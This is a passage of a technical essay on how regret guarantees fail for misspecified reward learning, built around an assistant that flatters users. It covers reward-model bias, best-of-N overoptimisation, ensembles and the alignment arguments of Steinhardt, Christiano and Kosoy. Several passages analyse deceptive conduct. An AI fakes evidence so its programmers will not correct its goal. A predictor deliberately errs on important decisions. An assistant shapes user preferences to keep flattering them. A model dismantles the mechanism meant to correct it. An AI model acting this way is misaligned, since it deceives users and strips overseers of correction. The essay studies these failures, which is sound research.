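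It reverses the tilt because the data contain a cycle. People prefer $b$ to $d$, $d$ to $c$, and $c$ to $b$, which no set of scores can reproduce. The fit instead ranks replies by their overall win rate, which depends on how often each pair comes up. Reply $d$ beats $c$ 94% of the time and $a$ 87% of the time, but it gets the lowest reward of the four because it nearly always loses to $b$, the reply that the model writes most often.

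In this example the reversal favours honesty, but swapping the labels of the two groups gives the harmful version, in which the log odds favour correction and the fitted reward favours agreement. The reversal also depends on how bias is measured. Agreeing replies win only 48.4% of the mixed comparisons, so the fitted reward contradicts the average log odds but matches the simple win rate.

Disagreement alone could not produce these numbers. If each person's choices were consistent, the frequencies around the cycle could add up to at most 200%, because each person could hold at most two of the three preferences $b$ over $d$, $d$ over $c$ and $c$ over $b$. Here they add up to 257%, so some individuals would have to contradict themselves.

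Shapira and colleagues prove that the reversal can't happen if the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. If the fit is inexact, the fitted reward still has the same direction as the bias when the bias exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the example, this threshold is nearly 9, far above 0.316.

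They also tested publicly available reward models on many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, comparing 64 agreeing replies with 64 correcting replies for each question. The agreeing replies got a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. These reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, but the assistant's situation is far from rare.

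### Whether there are true preferences to compare with

True regret compares the learner with $V^*$, a single function that gives every policy a true value. People may not have such a function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target for AI systems and instead propose norms suited to a system's social role. If they are right, it may seem odd to criticize a learner for high regret against preferences that don't exist.

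Preferences can be incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank an honest answer against a tactful silence without being indifferent between them, since slightly improving one still wouldn't decide the choice. No single list of numbers can represent this, but a set of lists can. The person then prefers one option to another only if every list ranks it higher. Suppose the set contains the assistant's true values and a second list that gives flattery −2, correction 1 and silence 2.

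| Reply | Regret by the first list | Regret by the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter | 5 | 4 |
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Stay silent | 3 | 0 |

There is no longer a single best reply or a single regret value. But flattery is the worst reply on both lists, with a regret of at least 4, so the complaint about the assistant holds even without complete preferences.

Preferences also change, sometimes for trivial reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of survey questions changed people's assessment of their own values. In another study, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle in decision theory after psychologists argued with them. A designer therefore has to decide which of a person's preferences count, such as those held before a conversation or those held after careful reflection. This decision matters especially if the assistant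 can change the person's preferences.

Conflict between people is harder, because someone has to decide how to add up their interests. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning leaves open whose reward to learn and how to combine different people's values. Gölz and colleagues use average utility, and their results depend on measuring everyone's utility on a common scale. In their 20%/80% population, reply $a$ is best because the minority values it at 1 and the majority values the alternatives at only 0.1. If we rescale everyone's utilities so that their favourites are worth 1, nobody's ranking of the replies changes, but each alternative now averages 0.8 and $a$ averages 0.2, so $a$ is no longer best.

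The common scale comes from assuming that everyone has the same $\beta$, which implies that people who choose less consistently care less. But the majority may care just as much and choose more carelessly. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that they can't show whether the assistant's users want flattery or only give in to it.

These are reasons not to treat $V^*$ as a fact to be discovered, but they don't strengthen the case for the relative guarantee. Without a standard from outside the list, the "best candidate" can only mean the one that predicts choices best, or the one that scores best by its own values. Every candidate passes the second test, so that test can't show that a learner was wrong to follow one of them, or that adding a candidate improved the list.

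The outside standard could be something other than a utility function, such as a set of acceptable value lists, as above, or a short list of outcomes that nearly everyone would reject. It could also be a norm for the assistant's role, for example that an adviser asked to check a piece of work should point out serious mistakes. That norm doesn't assign a number to how bad flattery is, so the regret formulas no longer apply as written. But following any of $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_3$ would break it, and a theorem that compares the learner only with those three would not show this.

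## How approximation error grows with optimisation, new inputs and influence on people

If a candidate's values are within ε of the truth on every option, a learner that follows it loses at most 2ε. But a learner may have to find that candidate by trial and error, or may meet inputs that were rare in its training data. It may also search through so many options that it finds the few a candidate badly overrates, or it may change what the person wants. In each case, a small error in the best candidate can cause a large loss.

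Some of this loss is the permanent kind of estimation error rather than approximation error in the strict sense. It occurs when a nearly correct candidate is on the list but the learner picks a worse one.

### Learning by trial and error

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation and a set of actions in each round, takes one action, and observes only that action's loss. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, study learners that predict the loss as a weighted sum of an action's $d$ features. Their benchmark is the action with the lowest true expected loss in each round, so they bound true regret. If the best candidate's predictions are always within ε of the truth, the total regret over $T$ rounds is at most about

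$$d\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning, which becomes negligible per round as $T$ grows. The second costs about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in every round, however long the learner continues. With ε = 0.05 and 100 features, this is 0.5, on a scale where losses run from −1 to 1. The 2ε limit for a learner that already knows which candidate to follow is only 0.1. Foster and colleagues cite a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

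A simple case shows where the $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Suppose the learner has tried 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and each result is 0.05 higher than the best linear model predicts. For an action with all 100 features equal to 0.1, the learner predicts the loss by multiplying each result by 0.1 and adding them up. The prediction is therefore too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is $\sqrt{100}$ times the error in each result. The learner could try this action too, but with 100 features there are far too many such actions to try them all.

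The proof also shows that the same square root comes from balancing two sources of regret. In the version with $K$ separate actions, a parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the learner favours the action that looks best. Trying other actions adds about $K/\gamma$ regret per round, and trusting a wrong model adds about $\gamma\varepsilon^2$. The sum is smallest at $\gamma = \sqrt{K}/\varepsilon$, where it equals $2\varepsilon\sqrt{K}$. With infinitely many actions, $d$ replaces $K$.

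Foster and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need ε as an input. It runs several copies of a learner, each tuned to a different amount of misfit, and learns which copy to follow. But they note that ε apparently can't be estimated without knowing the true losses. A designer can therefore use an algorithm that handles misfit about as well as possible and still not know how much regret the misfit adds.

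### Tasks with many steps

In reinforcement learning an action also affects which situations come next. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, consider $K$ attempts at a task with $H$ steps, and prove a regret bound of

$$\text{poly}(dH)\cdot\big(\sqrt{K} + K\zeta\big),$$

again leaving out logarithms. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the class, $\text{poly}(dH)$ is some polynomial in $d$ and $H$, and $\zeta$ is the misfit. The misfit has to be small only on average over the states and actions that a policy reaches, so the class can be badly wrong about places the policies rarely visit.

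The effect of approximation error depends on what the class approximates. Li and Yang cite a finding by Du and colleagues that even a small error in approximating the best achievable future reward can make learning exponentially harder. More positive results assume that the class approximates something more demanding, such as how actions lead to new states.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* gives a regret bound that depends on the square of the misfit $\zeta$. The bound covers learners that maximise reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, so a small $\eta$ keeps the learner close to the reference. With $\zeta = 0.1$, the squared misfit is 0.01, which looks like a big improvement.

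| Setting | Misfit term | Where the error must be small | Is regret measured in reward alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, Foster and colleagues | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ per round | On the actions offered, averaged over rounds | Yes |
| $H$-step tasks, Li and Yang | $\text{poly}(dH)\,\zeta$ per attempt | On average, where a policy goes | Yes |
| Bandits with a KL penalty | $\eta\zeta^2$ per round | On every action in every situation | No, reward minus the penalty |
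| $H$-step tasks with a KL penalty | $\eta H^3\zeta^2$ per attempt | On every action in every state, for the targets the learner fits | No, reward minus the penalty |

The two results with a KL penalty also assume finite classes, noise without extreme outliers, and a learner that knows $\zeta$, although the paper outlines a way around the last assumption.

The square comes from the penalty, which makes the learner respond to a small error by shifting only some probability from one action to the other. Near the maximum of a smooth function, a small shift lowers the function's value by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. Without the penalty, a small error can reverse the ranking of two actions and make the learner switch completely to the worse one.

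The improvement relies on a weaker benchmark, the policy that is best after subtracting the penalty. Suppose the reference policy writes two replies equally often and their true rewards are 1 and 0. With $\eta = 2$, the benchmark policy picks the better reply 88% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.12 below the maximum even if the reward model is perfect. Raising $\eta$ to 100 practically removes this loss, but with $\zeta = 0.1$ the misfit term $\eta\zeta^2$ is then 1, the full range of rewards. The misfit term is smaller than $\zeta$ only if $\eta$ is below $1/\zeta$, which is 10 here.

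The problem is worse for long tasks. With ten steps, $\eta = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the misfit term is 20 per attempt, although the total reward for an attempt can't exceed 10. The misfit would have to be about 0.02 to reduce the term to 1.

### New inputs

A model can fit its training data well while making all its errors on inputs that are rare in that data. If those inputs become common after training, the errors do too. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how this happens with least squares, the standard method of choosing the model with the lowest average squared error.

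Their construction has two candidates, $f$ and $g$. Suppose 1% of the training inputs show work with a serious mistake, and the other 99% are routine. Candidate $f$ is off by 0.05 on every input. Candidate $g$ is right on routine inputs and off by just under 0.5 on those with a serious mistake.

| Candidate | Error on routine inputs | Error on serious mistakes | Average squared error in training | Squared error if all inputs are serious mistakes |
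|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| $g$ | 0 | just under 0.5 | just under 0.0025 | just under 0.25 |

Least squares picks $g$, even with unlimited data. If people then start using the system mainly to check work with serious mistakes, its squared error is about 100 times what it would have been with $f$. In general, if some inputs become up to $C$ times as common as in training, the squared error can grow from $\varepsilon^2$ to $C\varepsilon^2$. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

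Their remedy compares each pair of candidates only on the inputs where the two differ by more than a threshold, and chooses the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. With a threshold of 3ε, or 0.15, the comparison leaves out the routine inputs, where $f$ and $g$ differ by only 0.05. On the serious mistakes, they differ by at least about 0.45, and $f$ clearly wins. This removes the advantage that let $g$ win, which came from doing slightly better on many routine inputs.

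The method keeps the squared error on new inputs below $17\varepsilon^2$ plus a term that shrinks with more data. In the example, $17\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0425, compared with 0.25 for least squares. The limit doesn't depend on $C$, but if $C$ is less than 17, the guarantee for least squares may be better. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, so for now it is mainly evidence that more data of the same kind could be used better.

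The guarantee holds only if some candidate is close to the truth on every input. If $g$ were the only candidate, its training error would still be low, and no method of choosing could help. The data must also show the right answer, apart from noise, and the assistant's record of users' choices doesn't.

### Searching harder for a high score

Optimisation also changes the inputs, because a system that searches for high-scoring replies tends to find those its reward model overrates. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates $N$ replies to a request and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

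In an invented example, 10% of a language model's replies are good, with a true value of 0.9, and 0.1% are flawed, with a true value of 0. The rest are ordinary, with a true value of 0.5. The reward model gives the flawed replies a score of 1 but scores all the others at their true value, so it is exactly right about 99.9% of the replies.

| Number of replies, $N$ | Chance of returning a flawed reply | Average score | Average true value |
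|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A little searching helps because it finds good replies. With much more searching, it starts to find flawed ones, and the average score keeps rising while the true value falls almost to zero. Model-scored regret therefore approaches zero as true regret approaches its maximum.

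*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N sampling has this problem in general once $N$ passes a certain point. In one experiment, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

They also prove a limit that applies to any way of choosing replies. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on replies from the original language model. Let $C$ measure how much more often a better policy writes its replies than the original model does. For example, if the better policy always gives a reply that the original model writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. Then, for any method, there are cases in which its regret against the better policy is at least

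$$\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε = 0.05 and $C$ = 100, this is 0.125. The reason is similar to the one for $f$ and $g$. An error of 0.5 on a reply that the original model writes 1% of the time adds 0.0025 to the average squared error, so the average can be low even if the reward model is wrong about the reply that matters. Fluri and colleagues likewise show that a policy that maximises a reward model can have high regret even when the reward model's training error is low.

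Huang and colleagues propose a method that penalises replies the original model was unlikely to write. Its performance matches the limit up to a constant factor and doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. But it can't beat the limit, and the penalty also makes it harder to find replies that are unusual because they are good.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, partly defend the simpler method, best-of-N. They judge it by win rate, how often its reply is better than one from the original model. By this measure, best-of-N is optimal if the developer chooses $N$ well, but it still gets worse when $N$ is too large. They argue that win rates are closer to how developers train and test reward models, since people usually provide comparisons rather than numerical scores.

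A win rate counts a slightly worse reply and a disastrous one as equal losses. Suppose the flawed replies in the example are worth −100 instead of 0. Best-of-50 still wins about 90% of the time against a single reply, but its average true value is now about −4, while a single reply averages 0.44. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model with few errors in pairwise comparisons does not guarantee low regret in true reward.

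Optimisation can also turn a sensible judgement about one step into a bad goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states, which we can picture as a student who is idle, revising or passing an exam. Their true rewards are 0, −1 and 3. An idle student who tries to revise succeeds half the time, a revising student can then pass, and a student who has passed becomes idle again. Under the best policy, the student repeats this cycle and earns an average of 0.5 per step.

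People may prefer revising to idleness because of what it leads to. If they compare states this way, the reward model that best fits their comparisons gives idleness 0, revising 1 and passing 2.5 (up to a constant). Under this model, revising forever earns 1 per step, while going round the cycle earns 0.875. The learner therefore never takes the exam and gets a true reward of −1 per step. If the true reward for passing were 101 instead of 3, the learner would still revise forever, and its true regret would rise from 1.5 to 26 per step.

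### Ensembles that share a mistake

Reward-model ensembles score a reply by combining several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates a flawed reply, others won't. They resemble the mixtures in the regret theorems, except that their members usually have fixed weights.

In a large early test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering requests helpfully, and summarising news articles accurately.

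On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. On the Reddit task, for example, the largest ones agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models that had started from different seeds each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose different replies more than half the time on the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, so the human data did not fully determine which replies were best.

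Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time. On the Reddit task, they measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model, with a larger reward model as the judge:

| Scoring method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same initial training but different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models, different initial training | 90% |

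Ensembles with more varied members did better. However, the judge was trained on the same human data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. When the researchers used a different language model as the judge, ensembles still did better, but stronger optimisation made the replies worse in more cases, according to that judge's win rates.

They also looked for mistakes that all the ensemble's members made. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of replies did. Reddit summaries became twice as long. On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. The ensemble could not correct these habits because its members all favoured them.

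The same would happen with the assistant's three candidates. All of them rate flattery above correction, so their mean, median and minimum do too. A cautious rule that lowers a reply's score when the candidates disagree would not detect a mistake they all make.

Later research has looked for ensembles that are more varied and need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs whose members share most of their network and designs that average the parameters of several reward models into one. It also cites work on the importance of diverse reward signals. But members that share more of their network may also share more of their mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that shared mistakes matter.

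In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use disagreement within an ensemble of preference models to decide where to ask for more human judgements. They train two language models against each other. One writes a reply, and the other writes an alternative that makes the ensemble disagree as much as possible about which is better. In small experiments with an artificial judge in place of people, this method found more comparisons that the ensemble disagreed about and got wrong. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble's members may agree on the wrong preference, and a search for disagreement would miss those cases. The assistant's candidates disagree about flattery and silence, so the search might select that pair for human judgement and never select flattery and correction.

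### Rare decisions with high stakes

Hedge's regret bound limits only the total regret, to about 107 units of loss over 10,000 rounds with ten candidates. If 20 of those rounds are decisions about someone's health or savings, the learner could get all 20 completely wrong while the best candidate gets them right, and still be well within the bound.

Paul Christiano's essay *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a predictor that is much better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each good prediction of that detail lets it deliberately give one completely wrong answer on an important decision without falling below human performance overall. If there are more trivial details than important decisions, it can get every important decision wrong and still do as well as a human in total.

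The essay calls this behaviour very unnatural and suggests a stronger benchmark to exclude it. The predictor would have to do as well as any simple modification of itself, such as a person who consults it but relies on their own judgement for important decisions. That person would easily beat the point-saving predictor. Christiano still calls the approach unsatisfying.

Another option is to multiply each loss by its importance. Suppose the 20 important decisions count 1,000 times as much as the others, and the learner knows this in advance. Repeating the Hedge proof with importance $m_t$ in round $t$ gives a bound of

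$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^2}.$$

This works out at about 4,800, or nearly five important decisions out of 20. The result would be almost the same without the other 9,980 rounds, because the bound doesn't account for what the learner might infer from trivial rounds about important ones. A guarantee for rare decisions is weak because they provide little evidence, even if the learner has a lot of experience overall.

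Losses can be unevenly distributed even without a scheming predictor. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulates a policy that learns from experience what people reward in different situations. After 20,000 generations, its average regret was about a fifteenth of the lowest that a fixed linear policy could achieve. Yet one run included 60 situations in which people never reward the policy for doing a task, and in 20 of them the learned policy did the task more often than the best-fitting fixed policy did. The learned policy is most likely to make this mistake in the situations it has seen least, because after $J$ experiences of such a situation it does the task with probability $1/(J+2)$, which is 10% after eight experiences and 0.1% after 998.

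The usual training goal of a high average reward has the same weakness. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a system that may learn to pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. Suppose the two conflict in 1% of training situations, and following the proxy in each of those loses 1 unit of reward. The average loss is 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may produce a system that follows the proxy. If conflicts become common later, the loss becomes large. The paper proves that minimising worst-case regret in training avoids this, because a loss of 1 then counts in full however rare the situation is. But this method requires knowing the true reward in the rare situations, and a learner whose candidates are all wrong doesn't know it.

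### Changing the person

The regret bounds for bandits and Hedge compare the learner with alternatives on the history the learner produced. This comparison makes sense for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't affect the weather. An assistant's replies may affect what its users want, in which case a different assistant would have had a different history.

Suppose an assistant either flatters or corrects a user once a day for 100 days. The user gets used to whatever the assistant did the day before, and this changes how much good each reply does:

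| User is used to | Value of flattery | Value of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 | 0 |
| Frankness | −2 | 3 |

The user starts out used to praise, and the assistant flatters every day, for a total of 100. Flattery was the better reply each day, because a user who is used to praise gets nothing from criticism, so the assistant's standard regret is zero. But an assistant that always corrected the user would have got 0 on the first day and 3 on each of the other 99, for a total of 297.

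To define the difference, let $v_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the true value of day $t$ given all the replies so far. Standard regret changes one day's reply at a time and leaves the past as it was:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Policy regret, a term due to Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), lets the alternative create its own past:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

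In the example, the policy regret is 297 − 100 = 197, and it grows by 2 each further day. A learner with no standard regret can therefore keep a user permanently in a state where flattery is the best available action.

Policy regret is harder to keep low. If a reply's influence lasts only a day or so, the learner can use one kind of reply for several weeks, then try the other and compare the results. But suppose flattery on the first day permanently harms some people, while correction on the first day permanently harms others. The learner has no evidence on the first day about which group a person is in, so for at least one of the groups, its chance of doing this harm is at least 50%.

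The calculation also requires comparing values before and after the person has changed. If flattery were worth 4 a day to a user who is used to praise, flattering every day would be worth 400 and the policy regret would be zero. Whether zero regret makes the flattery acceptable depends on which of the person's preferences count.

In his essay, Christiano similarly distinguishes two guarantees. The first compares the agent with others on a fixed sequence of payoffs. The second fixes how payoffs respond to the agent's actions, so an agent can also do well by influencing the payoffs. He considers the first easier to achieve and probably more useful for controlling AI, even though it ignores the agent's influence.

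One reason to agree with him is that the learner usually sees ratings, not true values. Suppose a user who is used to frankness rates correction at 3 and flattery at −2, but would rate flattery at 5 once used to praise. An assistant that takes each day's ratings as given keeps correcting the user and gets a total rating of 300 over 100 days. An assistant that minimises policy regret measured in ratings flatters from the start and gets one rating of −2 followed by 99 ratings of 5, a total of 493.

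## Alignment arguments that rest on relative guarantees

A regret bound limits how far a learner falls behind its best candidate. An argument that uses such a bound to show that an AI system will treat people well therefore also needs a premise about how good the best candidate is. Most people who have made these arguments state that premise, but they differ in how they support it and in whether "good" refers to forecasts, actions or values. In the lists of premises below, italics mark the one that connects the candidates to the truth.

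### Steinhardt's defence of online learning

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) argues against the belief that non-Bayesian methods need strong assumptions about the data. His main example is someone who bets on horse races knowing nothing about horses, but who sees everyone else's bets first. An online learning algorithm such as Hedge guarantees this person nearly the same average result as the best of the other bettors, even if there are a billion of them and their bets are correlated in complicated ways. With a billion bettors and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's bound on the gap between the person's average loss and the best bettor's falls to 0.05 per race after about 4,100 races.

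The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever the data, the learner's average loss is at most the best candidate's average loss plus a small regret.
2. *At least one candidate has a low average loss.*
3. Therefore the learner has a low average loss.

Steinhardt explicitly assumes that some model in the class has an error below a certain level, and derives the guarantee from that assumption. He considers this an advantage over the Bayesian guarantee, which he says assumes that the data came from the prior. He thinks that assumption is very rarely true.

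A commenter replied that the best model must be as accurate as the results you want, though it doesn't have to be perfect. On this view, online learning puts assumptions about the world into the choice of models, much as a Bayesian puts them into the prior. Including every possible model doesn't solve this, because the bound then becomes useless, as it did for the list with a candidate for every sequence of 20 answers.

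Steinhardt agreed that progress requires assumptions about structure. He was impressed that the bound holds for correlated or even adversarial data, and when the true hypothesis is not in the class. The two positions are compatible. Someone still has to use knowledge of the particular problem to argue that a good candidate is on the list. A gambler can do this by looking up how much the best bettor has won, but the assistant's designer has no record of how much good each candidate's advice has done.

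### Yudkowsky's smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle a self-improving AI that turns out to maximise smiles. In every earlier case, the AI has produced smiles by making people happy. Once it is intelligent enough to see that its programmers would correct this goal if they noticed it, it fakes the evidence. When it has nanotechnology, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces.

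Suppose one candidate value model ranks outcomes by happiness and another by smiles. If they have made the same forecasts about every observation so far, the data have not changed the odds between them. A learner with the correct candidate on its list can then have zero regret without learning which candidate is correct. The forecasts first differ when the AI can make smiles without people. An online learner would record a large loss in that round and adjust its weights for the next, but no people would be left to benefit from the adjustment.

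Bertrand Russell made a similar point with the example of a chicken that expects food from the man who feeds it every day, but one day he wrings its neck instead. If all the other chickens in the yard also expected food that day, this chicken had no regret relative to them.

Yudkowsky's rough proposal was a Bayesian AI that learns a utility function and asks its programmers when its models leave something ambiguous, perhaps after calculating the value of the answer. Steinhardt thought the smiles case was a bad test because judging whether a method solved it would require a lot of vague argument. He also doubted that a change of context would confuse an agent with roughly human intelligence. Another commenter replied that such changes often confuse humans.

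Steinhardt answered that the AI could use online learning with an extra action, "query programmer", that always has a small negative utility such as −0.001. The penalty is supposed to be small enough that the AI asks whenever it is seriously unsure, and large enough that it eventually acts on its own. Steinhardt added that the algorithm would need a way to bound the regret of the other actions, and thought his sketch was no less complete than Yudkowsky's.

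The two proposals are similar, although one came from a critic of Bayesian methods and the other from a defender. Both need the system to recognise the dangerous case as uncertain. Both also need an upper limit on the regret of an untried action, and past performance doesn't provide one.

Steinhardt acknowledged that, with no assumptions at all, moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode, and that a Bayesian prior only gives this possibility a low probability. He considered assuming that the process turning the AI's actions into utility is a computer program with a description length below $10^{15}$. But every such program has a counterpart, not much longer, that behaves identically up to the current decision and then attaches an enormous penalty to it. He left open which assumptions would justify confidence about actions like moving the speck of dust.

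Even without the trick programs, the assumption would guarantee very little. If the prior weight of a program halves with each extra bit, a program of $10^{15}$ bits has a weight of $2^{-10^{15}}$. The bound on the learner's log-loss regret against that program is about $7 \times 10^{14}$, so the learner could forecast badly for longer than any human project lasts and still satisfy the bound.

### Christiano's "not too hard" premise

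Paul Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* uses online guarantees to work out what people could safely build with an AI that predicts well. According to the essay, the regret depends on the kind of feedback. If the learner can check every candidate against each new observation, the regret grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If it can judge a candidate only by trying it, the regret typically grows in proportion to that number. For a million candidates, the regret is about 14 in the first case and a million in the second, up to constants.

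Christiano later relied on such guarantees in a plan called iterated amplification. A person works on a task with help from many copies of an AI model, $A$, each handling a piece of the task. Developers train $A$ on these pieces, and the person can then use the improved copies for harder tasks.

In an online discussion of the plan in 2018, a questioner pointed out that the regret bounds are all relative to a class of hypotheses, while in practice people care about performance against the ground truth. Wouldn't Christiano also have to show how well the class itself performs? He agreed that he needed to argue separately that some hypothesis in the class performs well, and explained that this was what he meant by calling a task "not too hard". His argument has four steps:

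1. If developers have set up the teamwork correctly, the team succeeds at a task that is "not too hard" as long as $A$ solves certain subtasks that are also "not too hard".
2. *Some single model in the comparison class solves those subtasks well on average, for the whole sequence of tasks.*
3. $A$ does almost as well as the best model in the class.
4. Therefore, with enough training, $A$ solves the subtasks well on average, and so the team succeeds on average.

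He supported the italicized premise in two ways. Some of the subtasks are concrete and don't get harder as AI models become more sophisticated, so developers can test in advance whether models are good enough at them. For the rest, he assumed that the AI can do something impactful, and hoped to argue that the subtasks needed to do it safely are no harder than that, or harder only by an amount that developers have already tested. This fits his goal of building safe systems that can compete with unsafe ones, since an AI that can't do anything impactful is less of a threat. He added that the real argument would not be this formal.

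The premise is easiest to accept for subtasks whose answers people can check. For other subtasks, it is not enough that some model in the class is able to perform well, because the learner follows whichever model has the lowest loss on the feedback it receives. An AI that can persuade a user of almost anything probably knows a great deal about that user, and some model in its class could surely use that knowledge to give good advice, but the learner may follow a different model. When the assistant's designer added $h_4$, the class contained a model that gives the right reply, yet the assistant kept flattering. "Performs well" therefore has to mean performing well on the training loss, and that loss has to track the true value.

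Christiano warns about this problem in his earlier essay. If developers train a predictor on questions they can answer and then use it on questions they can't, it may have learned to predict the answer they would give, even when that answer is wrong. They can't test for this if they can never produce data that distinguish their answer from the correct one. Amplification is meant to avoid the problem by breaking questions that people can't check into questions that they can. The first step of the argument has to establish that this works, and the regret bound does not help establish it.

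The argument's guarantee covers only average performance. Christiano wanted to use it for testing whether another model, $B$, is robust. He said that if $A$ gets 10% of these tests wrong, developers lose 10% of the tests, which is very different from $B$ failing catastrophically 10% of the time. They can keep testing. If the errors are independent, three tests in a row all miss a dangerous flaw only 0.1% of the time.

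However, 3,000 tests are no better than one if $A$ always overlooks the same kind of flaw. A bound on total loss allows errors to be concentrated in this way, as in Christiano's example of a predictor that accumulates points so that it can give bad answers later. The italic premise would rule this out only if it covered each dangerous kind of flaw separately, and if examples of each kind came up often enough in training for $A$ to learn from them.

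Checking also takes a lot of work, so developers might evaluate only a random sample of $A$'s decisions. If Hedge runs with ten candidates for 10,000 rounds and developers check 1% of them, it learns from about 100 rounds. Its regret on those rounds is at most about 10.7, which corresponds to about 1,070 over all the rounds, ten times the bound with full checking. This is still only about 0.11 per round. But the calculation relies on a random sample, and a user who reports only the problems they notice doesn't provide one.

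The questioner then raised the problem of unused regret. A model whose regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano agreed and said that guaranteeing one good result would then take 1,001 attempts, probably still a tiny fraction of all the training. The questioner replied that the mistakes might come after deployment, when the inputs have changed and human feedback is too slow to correct a fast AI. Christiano agreed that the system would then need more training data, and said the same is true of any machine learning system. He thought that if amplification works at all, it is more likely than not that developers could reduce the human's part to very simple questions or remove it.

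A common argument that good performance will survive a change of inputs is missing the same assumption. Amortila and colleagues note that a classical argument carries guarantees over from the old mix of inputs to a suitably similar new one, but requires a realizable class. The italicized premise requires only a model that performs well on average, which doesn't make the class realizable.

Another participant in the discussion objected that the value of an AI's behaviour isn't always a sum over separate decisions, since one wrong character can crash a program. Christiano himself described a harder case, in which the inputs change and the model decides that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it. An online guarantee assumes that the learner keeps receiving feedback after its mistakes, but this mistake would end that feedback.

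### A user too complex to model

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of alignment, raised the same difficulty against a proposal of her own. She had suggested defining alignment by a regret bound in which the user's beliefs and preferences at each moment keep the score. This avoids some of the problems of judging an AI by its own candidates. *It assumes that the AI's prior allows it to model the user accurately.*

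Kosoy thought the criterion seemed correct under that assumption. But she pointed out that the regret bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model. The AI may still have incomplete models that capture some regularities in those beliefs, and may act on them, but that might not be good enough.

Her point holds even for someone with fairly simple preferences. Suppose a user welcomes blunt criticism of private early drafts and public final versions, but hates it for public early drafts and private final versions. The AI's candidate value models all score privacy and stage separately and add the scores. If the four cases are equally common and the user's feelings are equally strong in each, the best candidate rates bluntness the same in all four. It is correct about the average effect of each feature, but the AI can't use it to decide when to be blunt.

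Kosoy worried mainly about AI systems of intermediate ability, which might be powerful enough to cause catastrophic damage but not to know that they shouldn't. A more capable system might be safer, because its models could be rich enough to include the user. To rely on that, developers would need to know that a system's understanding of people stays ahead of its power to affect them, and a regret bound doesn't compare the two. Kosoy therefore proposed requiring, in addition to the bound, that the AI not fail catastrophically even when it can't model the user.

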